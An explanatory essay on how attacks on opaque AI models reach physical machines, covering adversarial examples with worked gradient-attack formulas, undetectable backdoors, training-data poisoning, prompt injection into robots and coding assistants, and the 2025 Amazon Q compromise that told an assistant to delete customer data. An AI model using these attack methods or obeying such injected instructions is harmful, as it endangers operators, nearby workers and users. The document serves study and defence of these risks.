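# Cyber and physical risks to developers and operators from attacks on opaque AI systems

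## How an attack on an AI model can reach a machine

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written out by a programmer, as in older software. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the program's outputs are right often enough to be useful. Many of those outputs only appear on a screen, but others guide machines. A model in a car detects lane markings and pedestrians, and a model in a warehouse selects the parcel that a robot arm should lift. Roboticists now also build vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written request directly into robot movements.

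An attacker who can corrupt the output of an AI model that controls a machine may be able to move the machine. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that an attacker may not need to break into a robot's motor controller if manipulating the model's inputs has the same effect.

Developers and operators bear the consequences. The developer is the organisation that trains the model or builds it into a product, including its engineers and test staff. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the machine, including drivers, plant staff and maintenance crews. One company can be both, as when a carmaker runs its own test fleet.

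### Opaque models and closed models

A model is opaque when nobody, including its developer, can read its internal computation well enough to predict where it will fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, explains that such models spread information widely across billions or trillions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Techniques for interpreting a model's internals rely on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead. An engineer with access to every weight in a car's vision model may still not know which marks on a road sign would make it fail.

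A model is closed, as distinct from opaque, when its developer withholds the weights and training data from the people who use it. People call both closed and opaque models "black boxes", but *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes a function too complicated for any human to comprehend from one that is proprietary. A model can be either without being the other. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is closed, but its documentation indicates that it is not too complicated to understand, according to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026). A large neural network whose developer publishes every weight is open but still opaque.

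*Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three levels of opacity. Opacity is shallow when, for example, a bank customer does not know why a system refused a credit card but the bank could find out. In standard opacity the experts do not know either, and in deep opacity they could not possibly know. Philosophers disagree about how much of modern AI is deeply opaque, but the dispute hardly matters to an engineer who must decide this year whether a robot may work beside people, because the explanation is missing either way. Disclosure lets outsiders examine a closed model, but it does not explain a model that experts themselves do not understand.

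A white-box attack is made with access to the model's weights, and a black-box attack is made without it. The terms describe the attacker's access, not whether anyone understands the model. Withholding the weights makes an attack harder but does not rule it out, since the attacker can query the model and observe its outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target.

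### The main kinds of attack

An adversarial attack manipulates a model's inputs, training data or weights to make it behave as the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of such attacks, distinguishes attacks during training from attacks on a model already in use.

**Altered inputs.** An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. The change may not mislead a person. In the standard physical example, black and white stickers on a road sign cause a vision model to identify it as a different sign, although a driver can still recognize it.

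**Poisoned data and backdoors.** An attacker who controls part of the training data can add or change examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. The attacker can also use the data to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Backdoors can also be planted directly in the weights. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that inherits a backdoor from its language model. Whenever an instruction includes the phrase "for testing only", the robot's safety-related behaviour disappears. Without the phrase the robot works normally, so ordinary testing would probably miss the fault.

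**Prompt injection.** A language model receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone adds text to that material, and the model follows the added text as an instruction. For example, someone could tape a written command to a wall where a robot's camera will capture it. Liu and colleagues point out that the camera and the text recognition may work perfectly in such a case; the error is in treating the notice as an instruction from the robot's owner.

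**Jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, whereas in prompt injection it is often a third party. A household robot might refuse to mix bleach with ammonia, because the mixture gives off toxic gas, but comply when the user says it is a prop for a school play.

An attacker can also reach the machine without tampering with the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that many AI systems are open to ordinary cyberattacks, including attacks on the computers that run them. Sinha and colleagues observe that robot models are often too large to run on the robot, so the robot sends its camera images to a remote server, and an intruder on that connection could edit a warning sign out of the picture or send movement commands directly. The model may still work as its developer intended, but it receives a false image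 or is bypassed.

### From access to harm

A wrong output is not yet an injury. Between the two lies a chain of events, and the attacker needs every link:

1. The attacker gains access, whether to the training data, the network or merely the stretch of road in front of the camera.
2. The model gives a wrong output.
3. Software turns the output into a command.
4. A motor, valve or brake carries out the command.
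5. No safeguard intervenes.
6. Someone gets hurt, or something breaks.

Not every attack passes through all six links. An intruder who seizes the controller skips the second and often the third. For this reason, Liu and colleagues record where an attacker first got in separately from the path the error then took and from its final effect. An investigator who sees a robot arm swing the wrong way can infer little from that about whether the problem began with a password, a poisoned dataset or a notice on the wall.

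Each movement the machine makes also changes the next camera image, which the model then works from. *BadWAM* (2026) studied attacks on models that predict a robot's surroundings and choose its movements together. It recalculated the attack every time the robot replanned, because small shifts in movement can accumulate and ruin a task only several plans later, an effect that a test on one still image cannot detect.

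Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack produced the intended result. The figure means little unless the reader knows which result they counted. A 90 per cent success rate may mean that the model named the wrong object in 90 per cent of trials, or that a vehicle left its lane in that many.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a warehouse runs driverless forklift trucks. On each truck, an AI model checks camera images for people in the aisle ahead, and planning software treats the aisle as clear only after the model detects nobody for several frames in a row. A separate laser scanner stops the truck when anything comes too close. An intruder tries to attach a printed patch to a pallet, where it would make the model miss a worker standing nearby.

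If each number is the chance that a link holds given that all the earlier links held, the chance of injury is simply their product:

P(injury) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

| Link | Separate laser scanner | Emergency stop uses the same camera model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Patch gets into the truck's view | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2. Model misses the worker | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3. Software commands the truck to drive on | 0.30 | 0.90 |
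| 4. Motor carries out the command | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5. Emergency stop does not act | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 6. Truck hits and injures the worker | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Chance of injury** | **0.0005 (about 1 in 2,000)** | **0.023 (about 1 in 43)** |

In the column with the laser scanner, the attack succeeds against the model nine times in ten but injures someone only about once in two thousand attempts. An attack that always succeeded would raise the chance of injury only from 0.049 to 0.054 per cent, while a scanner that failed half as often would halve it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues that found a similar gap between fooling the model and affecting the machine in a complete chain of self-driving software. Attacks that made the detector miss its object more than 70 per cent of the time could still fail to affect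 the driving once tracking, planning and control ran after the detector.

Suppose the warehouse now saves money by removing the scanner and running the emergency stop from the camera model. The new stop also fails only one time in twenty in routine tests, because the model detects people well under those conditions. Under attack, the stop and the model tend to fail together. The planning software also does worse, because it filters out random misses by waiting for several frames, and the patch causes the same miss in frame after frame. The chance of injury is now 48 times higher, although the attack success rate is unchanged.

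The multiplication is correct in both columns. But it would be wrong to carry 0.30 and 0.05 over from tests without an attacker, because that treats the links as independent, meaning that a failure at one does not change the odds of failure at the next. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes the general point that robustness to random corruption is not evidence of robustness to an adversary who adapts. A second model does not necessarily add a second layer of defence either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that separately developed models may process information in similar ways and share the same weaknesses.

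Repetition also raises the risk, which a chance per attempt does not show. Once the patch is on the pallet, the intruder does not need to get in again. If trucks meet a worker beside it 500 times before anyone notices, and the laser-scanner odds apply independently to each meeting, the chance of at least one injury is about 14 per cent. That figure already allows for the four-in-five chance that the intruder never gets the patch in place.

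### Who is at risk

An attack can reach developers before any customer has the machine. An intruder with an engineer's stolen credentials could alter training data, weights or the software that ships with them. Tampering can also come from a supplier, because roboticists often build on a language or vision model that another company trained and, as Sinha and colleagues note, can seldom see all the data behind it. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), written for Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes a typical system in which the developer keeps retraining the model on data from daily operation. Corrupted data from a customer's site can therefore end up in the next version.

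People who work near a prototype robot are also at risk. Teaching a robot to behave safely in dangerous situations may require recordings of them, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that collecting these may put people in harm's way. Security testing carries the same risk. The *BadWAM* team ran its attacks only in simulation because it was deliberately searching for movements whose consequences "cannot be bounded in advance". Simulation is a sensible way to protect staff, but it doesn't establish what the attack would do to a real robot arm.

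Operators face the risk for as long as the machine runs. A bad command can injure plant workers and drivers, or damage the equipment and whatever it is handling. Attackers can also do damage by making a machine stop. Liu and colleagues list frozen movement and denial of service among the possible results of jailbreaking a robot, and Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks, which slow a model down and increase its power use. If all the forklifts in a warehouse halt for obstacles that are not there, shipments stop even though nobody is injured. The operator also usually knows the least about the model, because it did not train the model and cannot inspect it if it is closed.

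### Three views of the danger

One view is that the model is the weak point, because attackers can find inputs that make it fail and its developer cannot foresee or remove them all. Another is that ordinary intrusion is the larger danger, because someone with a stolen password can command the machine directly and has little reason to study the model. A third is that independent limits can contain a model that nobody understands. These limits are safeguards outside the model that restrict what the machine can do, whatever the model outputs.

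In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) find a similar split in research on robots and vehicles, between those who worry about a "vulnerable brain" and those concerned with a "fragile body". They think both groups miss failures that arise between the parts, when actions that are each safe on their own add up to an unsafe one.

Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether attacks on models still work outside the laboratory, on a moving machine in changing light, whether developers can find the weaknesses first, and what real attackers bother to do. Vassilev and colleagues describe two real cases that do not clearly support either side. People trying to get past a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages attacked the model by cropping, masking and blurring images rather than using sophisticated mathematics. People trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently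 attacked a face recognition service with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people.

The case for independent limits depends on whether they fail separately from the model and whether anyone can specify them. Engineers can state a maximum speed or a forbidden zone in numbers, and have had methods for enforcing such limits for decades. A rule against mixing bleach with ammonia is much harder to express in numbers, since the robot's position and speed may be acceptable while it pours.

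## The view that the model itself is the weak point

On this view, an attacker does not need to break into anything, because the right input will make the model fail even when every other part of the machine works as designed. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, made this case to American policymakers. In its opening example, a terrorist needs only $1.50 worth of tape, because a few pieces on a stop sign can make a self-driving car mistake the sign for a green light. Comiter attributes the weakness to limits in the learning algorithms that "currently cannot be fixed", rather than to a programmer's mistake.

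Comiter reasons that a model learns statistical patterns from its training data, and that these patterns work well on similar data but break easily on anything else. An attacker can alter a stop sign in far more ways than a developer's collection of pictures can cover. Because the model has no other source of knowledge, anyone who corrupts the training data also corrupts the model. Neural networks are also opaque, so a developer may be unable to tell an attack from ordinary bad performance.

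CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion in *Hacking AI*. It found that developers often cannot patch these flaws the way they patch ordinary software, that some attacks need little or no access to the victim's network, and that defenders "appear to be losing". The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to adversarial attacks. *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, a 2025 opinion article from the University of Edinburgh, calls this an "impossibly high bar".

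These works are written for policymakers and general readers, and their claim that the weakness "cannot be fixed" is strong. Whether it holds depends on the technical research behind it.

### No faulty line to repair

An ordinary software bug is in a specific place in the code. If a program copies an incoming message into a space that is too small for it, an engineer can find the line that does the copying and add a length check. The fix then works for every message an attacker might send.

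A neural network can give a wrong answer even when the code that runs it does the arithmetic correctly. The error comes from how the weights act together on a particular input, and the same weights give the right answer on nearly all ordinary inputs. Changing them to correct one answer can change others too.

A developer can partly protect a model by retraining it. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and adds the altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports a test of this on a network that reads handwritten digits. The ordinary network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered digits, while the adversarially trained network misread 17.9 per cent.

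The retrained network still had weaknesses, and they partly differed from the original network's. Attacks computed against it made the original network fail only 40.9 per cent of the time, less than half as often as attacks computed against the original itself. The retrained network was also still confident when it was wrong, at 81.4 per cent on average. The 17.9 per cent failure rate probably understates its vulnerability. Attacks computed against the original network succeeded against the retrained one 19.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than attacks tailored to it, so the tailored attacks were evidently no longer finding the worst inputs. An attacker who has the weights can use either kind.

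### How small changes add up

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose that a positive score means "stop sign" and that the attacker may change each input value by at most ε. Call the changes η. The new score is w·x + w·η, so the attacker only has to make w·η as negative as possible. To do that, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change then pushes the score the same way and none of them cancel:

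largest shift = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × n × m

Here m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The limit on each change stays the same however many values there are, but the total shift grows with n.

A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the file stores 256 levels, the smallest change it can record is 1/255. A person would not notice if every value changed by that amount, but in a linear model with an average weight size of 0.01, the score could shift by up to 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. In logistic regression, a standard linear method, a score of 3 for "stop sign" means a probability of 95 per cent. An attacker who makes this change can lower the score to −2.9, which means a probability of 5 per cent.

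Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because each random change is as likely to raise it as to lower it and most of them cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is about 0.015. The attacker's changes produce a shift nearly 400 times larger. Training on random noise therefore gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit-reading networks on randomly altered images and found that their attack still caused errors on 86 to 90 per cent of digits.

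The same calculation applies to a sticker on a sign. A sticker that fills 1 per cent of the image changes only about 1,500 values, but it can change each one a lot. If each value moves by half the brightness range in the direction the attacker chooses, the shift is about 7.5.

Real linear models behave as the formula predicts. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 per cent of them. When they moved every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, following the signs of the weights, it misclassified 99 per cent. These images have only 784 values, so the attack needed a larger ε than in the example above, but people could still read the digits.

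### Attacks on deep networks

A deep network has many layers, with steps between them that are not linear, so it has no single list of weights to push against. Close to any one image, though, a linear approximation often works well enough. The attacker needs the gradient, a list that gives, for each input value, how fast the model's error would grow if that value rose slightly. Developers already compute gradients during training, where they hold the image fixed and adjust the weights to reduce the error. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase it:

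η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

J measures the error, and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input. The "sign" keeps only the direction of each change, as in the linear case. This attack produced the 89.4 per cent figure, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 per cent. On small colour photographs, with ε set at 0.1, a different network failed 87 per cent of the time.

One step is often enough, but attackers can do better by taking many small steps. In projected gradient descent, the attacker changes the image slightly, recomputes the gradient, and changes the image again, bringing any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. All of these figures count wrong labels on digital images. They don't show whether the attacks would work on a moving vehicle, whose camera may never capture the exact pixels that the attacker calculated.

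### Why attacks transfer

The gradient attack is a white-box attack, since it needs the model's weights. But adversarial examples often transfer, which means that an image altered to mislead one model also misleads another. An attack developed on a substitute can therefore work on a closed model, so keeping the weights secret protects a model less than it would if its weaknesses were unique to it.

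Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer between models to the direction in which an attack changes an image. They found that once an image had moved far enough in that direction, the model's answers stayed wrong over long, unbroken stretches, so the attacker did not have to hit an exact point. Models that learn the same task also tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one will tend to harm another. To check this, Goodfellow's team gave a simple linear classifier digits that had been altered to mislead a deep network. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6 per cent of the time. The team did not claim that their explanation accounted for every shared error.

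Combining the answers of twelve networks, each trained from a different random starting point, did not help much either. An attack computed on all twelve made the group fail 91.1 per cent of the time, and an attack computed on only one still made it fail 87.9 per cent of the time.

Attacks developed against one model do not always work on another, however. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on data they could control exactly. When the data left the networks free to arrange their internal features differently, only 5 per cent of attacks transferred from one network to another. When patterns in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98 per cent did. This suggests that secrecy protects a developer most when its training data differ from anything an attacker could collect,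 and does little when both have trained on the same public images.

### What causes the weakness?

Researchers have not settled on a cause. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity. Developers choose network designs that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train, but in such designs many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. RBF networks, which are much less linear, had an average confidence of only 1.2 per cent in their wrong answers under attack. But they did not generalize well, and deeper models intended to have similar resistance trained badly.

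A later test undermines linearity as a full explanation of why these attacks work on deep networks. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and are exactly linear within each one. If linearity were the whole explanation, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the attack's direction than in a random one. The derivation for linear models still holds, and gradient attacks still work because the gradient only has to point roughly the right way.

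Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the weakness comes from the training data. Images contain patterns that people do not notice but that help to predict the label, and training rewards a model for using them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues that is hard to explain otherwise. They altered pictures until a model misclassified them, for example dogs as cats, then gave the pictures those wrong labels and trained a new model on them. The new model learned to classify unaltered pictures correctly. The alterations to the dog pictures must have carried real information about cats, even though a person would still see dogs.

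Gorton and Lewis themselves favour a cause inside the network. A feature is something a network has learned to register, such as a wheel or a patch of fur. Networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting many features share the same ones, which researchers call superposition. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, separates 1,000 categories using only 512 numbers. The cost is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates others:

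reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

Here a is how strongly a feature is present, v is the direction that represents it inside the network, and the sum runs over all the other features. In an ordinary image few features are present, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features so that their contributions add up, just as small changes to many pixels add up in the linear model.

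Gorton and Lewis studied toy networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units, so features shared units. They found that more of this sharing, called superposition, made attacks more damaging, and that adversarial training reduced it. With ResNet-18 they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a real network. They call superposition a major cause of vulnerability to these attacks and perhaps the main one. The toy networks give decent support for calling it a major cause, but these experiments can't establish that it is the main one.

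Stevinson and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that superposition is enough to create the weakness but not necessary for it. When they gave a small network as many internal dimensions as it had classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In image classifiers, interference between classes closely predicted the form of the attacks when ten classes shared two dimensions (correlation 0.89). When each class could have its own dimension, the correlation fell to 0.16, yet some attacks still succeeded.

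The 1,000 failures need careful interpretation because the task was artificial. The right answer was a simple sum of the inputs, and the network learned that rule, so any change that altered its answer also altered the right answer and could not count as a mistake. Nobody can write down a rule like that for recognizing stop signs. A trained model only approximates the rule people use, and attackers exploit inputs where the two differ.

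These accounts may all be partly right. Each ties the weakness to something developers want, whether easy training, the use of every helpful pattern in the data, or a network that stores a lot in a small space. The weakness is therefore hard to remove without losing something useful. This claim is more modest than Comiter's, and the evidence supports it better.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

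Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that training leaves by accident, but a dishonest supplier can also plant a weakness deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model passes the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. A robot maker that buys its vision model from a supplier faces much the same risk.

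They prove two main results, and each depends on assumptions.

When the buyer can only query the model, the supplier can add a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that is easy to verify but practically impossible to forge without the secret key. The check treats part of each input as a possible signature and, if the signature is valid, makes the model produce whatever output the supplier wants. Without the key, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The proof does not show that the check stays hidden from a buyer who inspects the weights.

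**Buyers who hold the weights and training data.** This result covers a buyer who holds all the weights and training data. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from a clean one, provided that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof applies to a particular kind of network with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights are random and fixed and training adjusts only the output layer. A similar result for another simple network rests on a different hardness assumption.

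Developers of modern vision and language models, by contrast, adjust every layer over many rounds of training. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a fully hidden backdoor would survive this, and they call their result a proof of concept. This backdoor also has a practical flaw for the supplier. Its trigger is the same change added to every input, so anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original can activate the backdoor too. The signature version does not have this flaw, and they show how to build it into a network that the usual kind of further training leaves unchanged.

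A buyer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the buyer knows roughly how large the trigger is. But a supplier who expects this defence can make the trigger so large that the noise needed to mask it also makes the model perform badly on ordinary inputs.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

An outsider without access to a model's weights may still be able to influence its training data, because developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some fixed percentage of that text to poison a model, which would make attacks on the largest models infeasible.

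Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The backdoor worked if a model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish, which the researchers measured by how unpredictable the text became.

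The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. If the pattern holds, poisoning gets easier as training sets grow, because the attacker needs no more documents and has more places to hide them.

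The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in fine-tuning, the later stage when a developer adapts a finished model to a particular job. The team planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate these contractors, although how practical this would be is less well studied.

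The study does not show that an attacker could take over a robot with 250 web pages. Anthropic describes the backdoors, which make a model output gibberish, as simple and low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the web-text backdoors survive the safety training that developers apply before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. They also leave open whether a more complicated behaviour, such as a harmful action in one particular setting, would need more documents.

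A poisoner of this sort has less power than Goldwasser's supplier. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Such an attacker depends on the training process to learn the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. If training can learn the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too, so a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn cannot be planted through training. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with this. The attacker's and defender's success rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was hard.

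However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. A developer who does not suspect a backdoor has no such examples, and may get them only after something has gone wrong. Kaneko's result is therefore useful for investigating an accident, but of limited help to the engineer who must approve the model beforehand.

### Does opacity cause the weakness?

The linear model is strong evidence against blaming these attacks on opacity. An engineer can print every weight of the classifier that separates 3s from 7s and see exactly how it reaches each answer, yet it failed on 99 per cent of the altered digits. Being able to read the weights even helps the attacker, who needs only their signs to work out how to alter a digit.

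Understanding a model does not guarantee that it can be fixed, as linear models show, though Comiter may be right that "we cannot reliably fix what we do not understand". Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot keep its answer constant around each training example and still give different answers to different examples. A deep network is capable of both, though training may not find the right weights. A manufacturer who replaced an opaque network with a simple, readable model could end up with a machine that is just as easy to attack and performs worse.

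Opacity hides where the weakness lies and which inputs trigger it. For the linear model, the engineer can calculate the smallest change that would reverse any answer by dividing the score by the total size of the weights. In the earlier example that is 3 ÷ 1,505, or about 0.002, which is half of one brightness level. The engineer therefore knows before anyone installs the model that a one-level change can defeat it on that image, and can repeat the calculation for every other image in the test set. No calculation that simple exists for a deep network. A successful gradient attack proves there is a weakness, but an attack can also fail because it searched poorly, as the retrained digit reader showed.

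Superposition may also explain why opacity and weakness often occur together. When many features share the same neurons, researchers have trouble saying what any one neuron does, and attackers can exploit the interference between features. Gorton and Lewis note that adversarially trained networks tend to be easier to interpret, which fits this explanation. If superposition causes both problems, untangling the features might reduce them, though it would probably also reduce how much a network of a given size can store.

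Backdoors depend on opacity much more directly than adversarial examples do. An adversarial example still works when everyone understands the model, but a buyer who understands what the weights do can find a hidden backdoor. In Goldwasser's strongest result, the buyer has every parameter of a small network and still cannot tell whether someone tampered with it.

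## The view that ordinary intrusion is the larger danger

An intruder with an engineer's stolen password can replace the model, change what other software does with its answers, or send commands straight to the motors. People who hold this view can accept that models are easy to mislead, but they think attackers will rarely bother, because breaking into the surrounding computers takes less effort and lets them do more.

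The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first line against "many (probably most) adversarial attacks". The committee reasoned that most of these attacks need access to the data, the model or its outputs, which ordinary security can restrict. It also judged that familiar threats, such as software flaws and dishonest insiders, "frequently dominate" the new ones from AI. These conclusions rest on expert judgment rather than a count of attacks, and the committee acknowledged that an enemy can still mislead a model with camouflage, however well the Air Force protects its networks.

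### What attackers have done so far

The most direct evidence comes from Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then studied a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

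Their explanation is that an attacker picks the working method that takes the least money and effort. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting the attacker's queries to the model, which leaves out the attacker's own time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from leading security conferences, and found that only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

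A model is also often one part of a larger defence. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first ones block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts. Few events reach the layer where deep learning is mostly used, so an attacker who can mislead the model there still has to get past the other layers.

This evidence has gaps. Apruzzese's team asked in their conference slides whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered "We cannot prove it (yet)". A successful adversarial example may look like an ordinary mistake by the model, so it might never be reported as an attack. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) found few suitable case studies of any kind. Phishing and spam are also businesses that need to reach many victims while spending little on each, whereas someone who wants to crash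 one particular vehicle might be willing to spend much more.

People who disguise a phishing page are still attacking the model. An attacker can even find adversarial examples without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes one who makes random changes to a file, keeps the most successful and tries again. There is therefore better evidence that attackers use simple methods than that they don't attack the model.

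Later works repeat the argument without adding much evidence. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, write that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. They cite Apruzzese's team for this and add a large condition, "assuming cyber access". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about models that detect network intrusions and also cites Apruzzese.

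### Ways into the system

A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof of identity, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that programs use in place of a password). What an intruder gains from a stolen credential depends on what its owner was allowed to do. A stolen token might open only a folder of training images, or it might let the intruder send a new model to every machine in a fleet. An administrator's account on one of those machines can give the intruder direct control of its motors.

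An intruder may not need to alter the model. Suppose the model in the warehouse forklift gives each person it detects a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the planning software ignores scores below 0.5. If an intruder raises this threshold to 0.99, the software will ignore a worker whom the model detected with a score of 0.9. The model still works as designed, but only the separate laser scanner can now stop the forklift.

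Developers often download a trained model as a file and build on it. Pickle, a common format for such files, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved model, and an attacker can add an instruction to run a program. The program starts when a developer loads the file, before the model processes any input. It has the developer's permissions, so it can copy passwords or alter other models on the same computer.

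Smith and Ingram cite reports of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in early 2024. A year later, people were still finding files there that exploited the same weakness. Safer ways of loading models do not always help. The AI library Keras added a safe mode but still ran the old, vulnerable code for files from older versions, so an attacker could get around the safe mode by supplying a file in the old format.

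Programmers build on packages of code that other people wrote, which an installer downloads automatically. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. Test versions of the AI framework PyTorch needed a package with the same name from a different index, but the installer gave priority to PyPI. It therefore downloaded the malicious package, which sent usernames, system settings and personal files to the attacker.

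A tampered package can also change what a machine does. Smith and Ingram point out that a compromised library could add noise to images before the model receives them. The weights would stay the same, but the model would perform worse.

An AI coding assistant reads a programmer's files and can run commands on the programmer's computer, so text hidden in one of those files can work as a prompt injection. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, acknowledged such a weakness in two of its assistants. If a programmer with an open chat session asked the assistant to examine a malicious file, the assistant could run certain commands without asking for confirmation. Invisible characters could sometimes disguise the commands.

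Coding assistants also have ordinary software flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes one in the software underlying Amazon Q. If a programmer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's settings could run automatically, regardless of the model's output. The attacker could then gain much of the programmer's access, which may include the passwords and code for a robot's next update.

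### Two compromises in 2025

In July 2025 an attacker used an ordinary intrusion to deliver an instruction to an AI model. The attacker put malicious code into Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the cause to an access token with excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public source code, and Amazon's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. The code instructed the AI assistant to delete data from customers' computers, McLaughlin reported in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool*.

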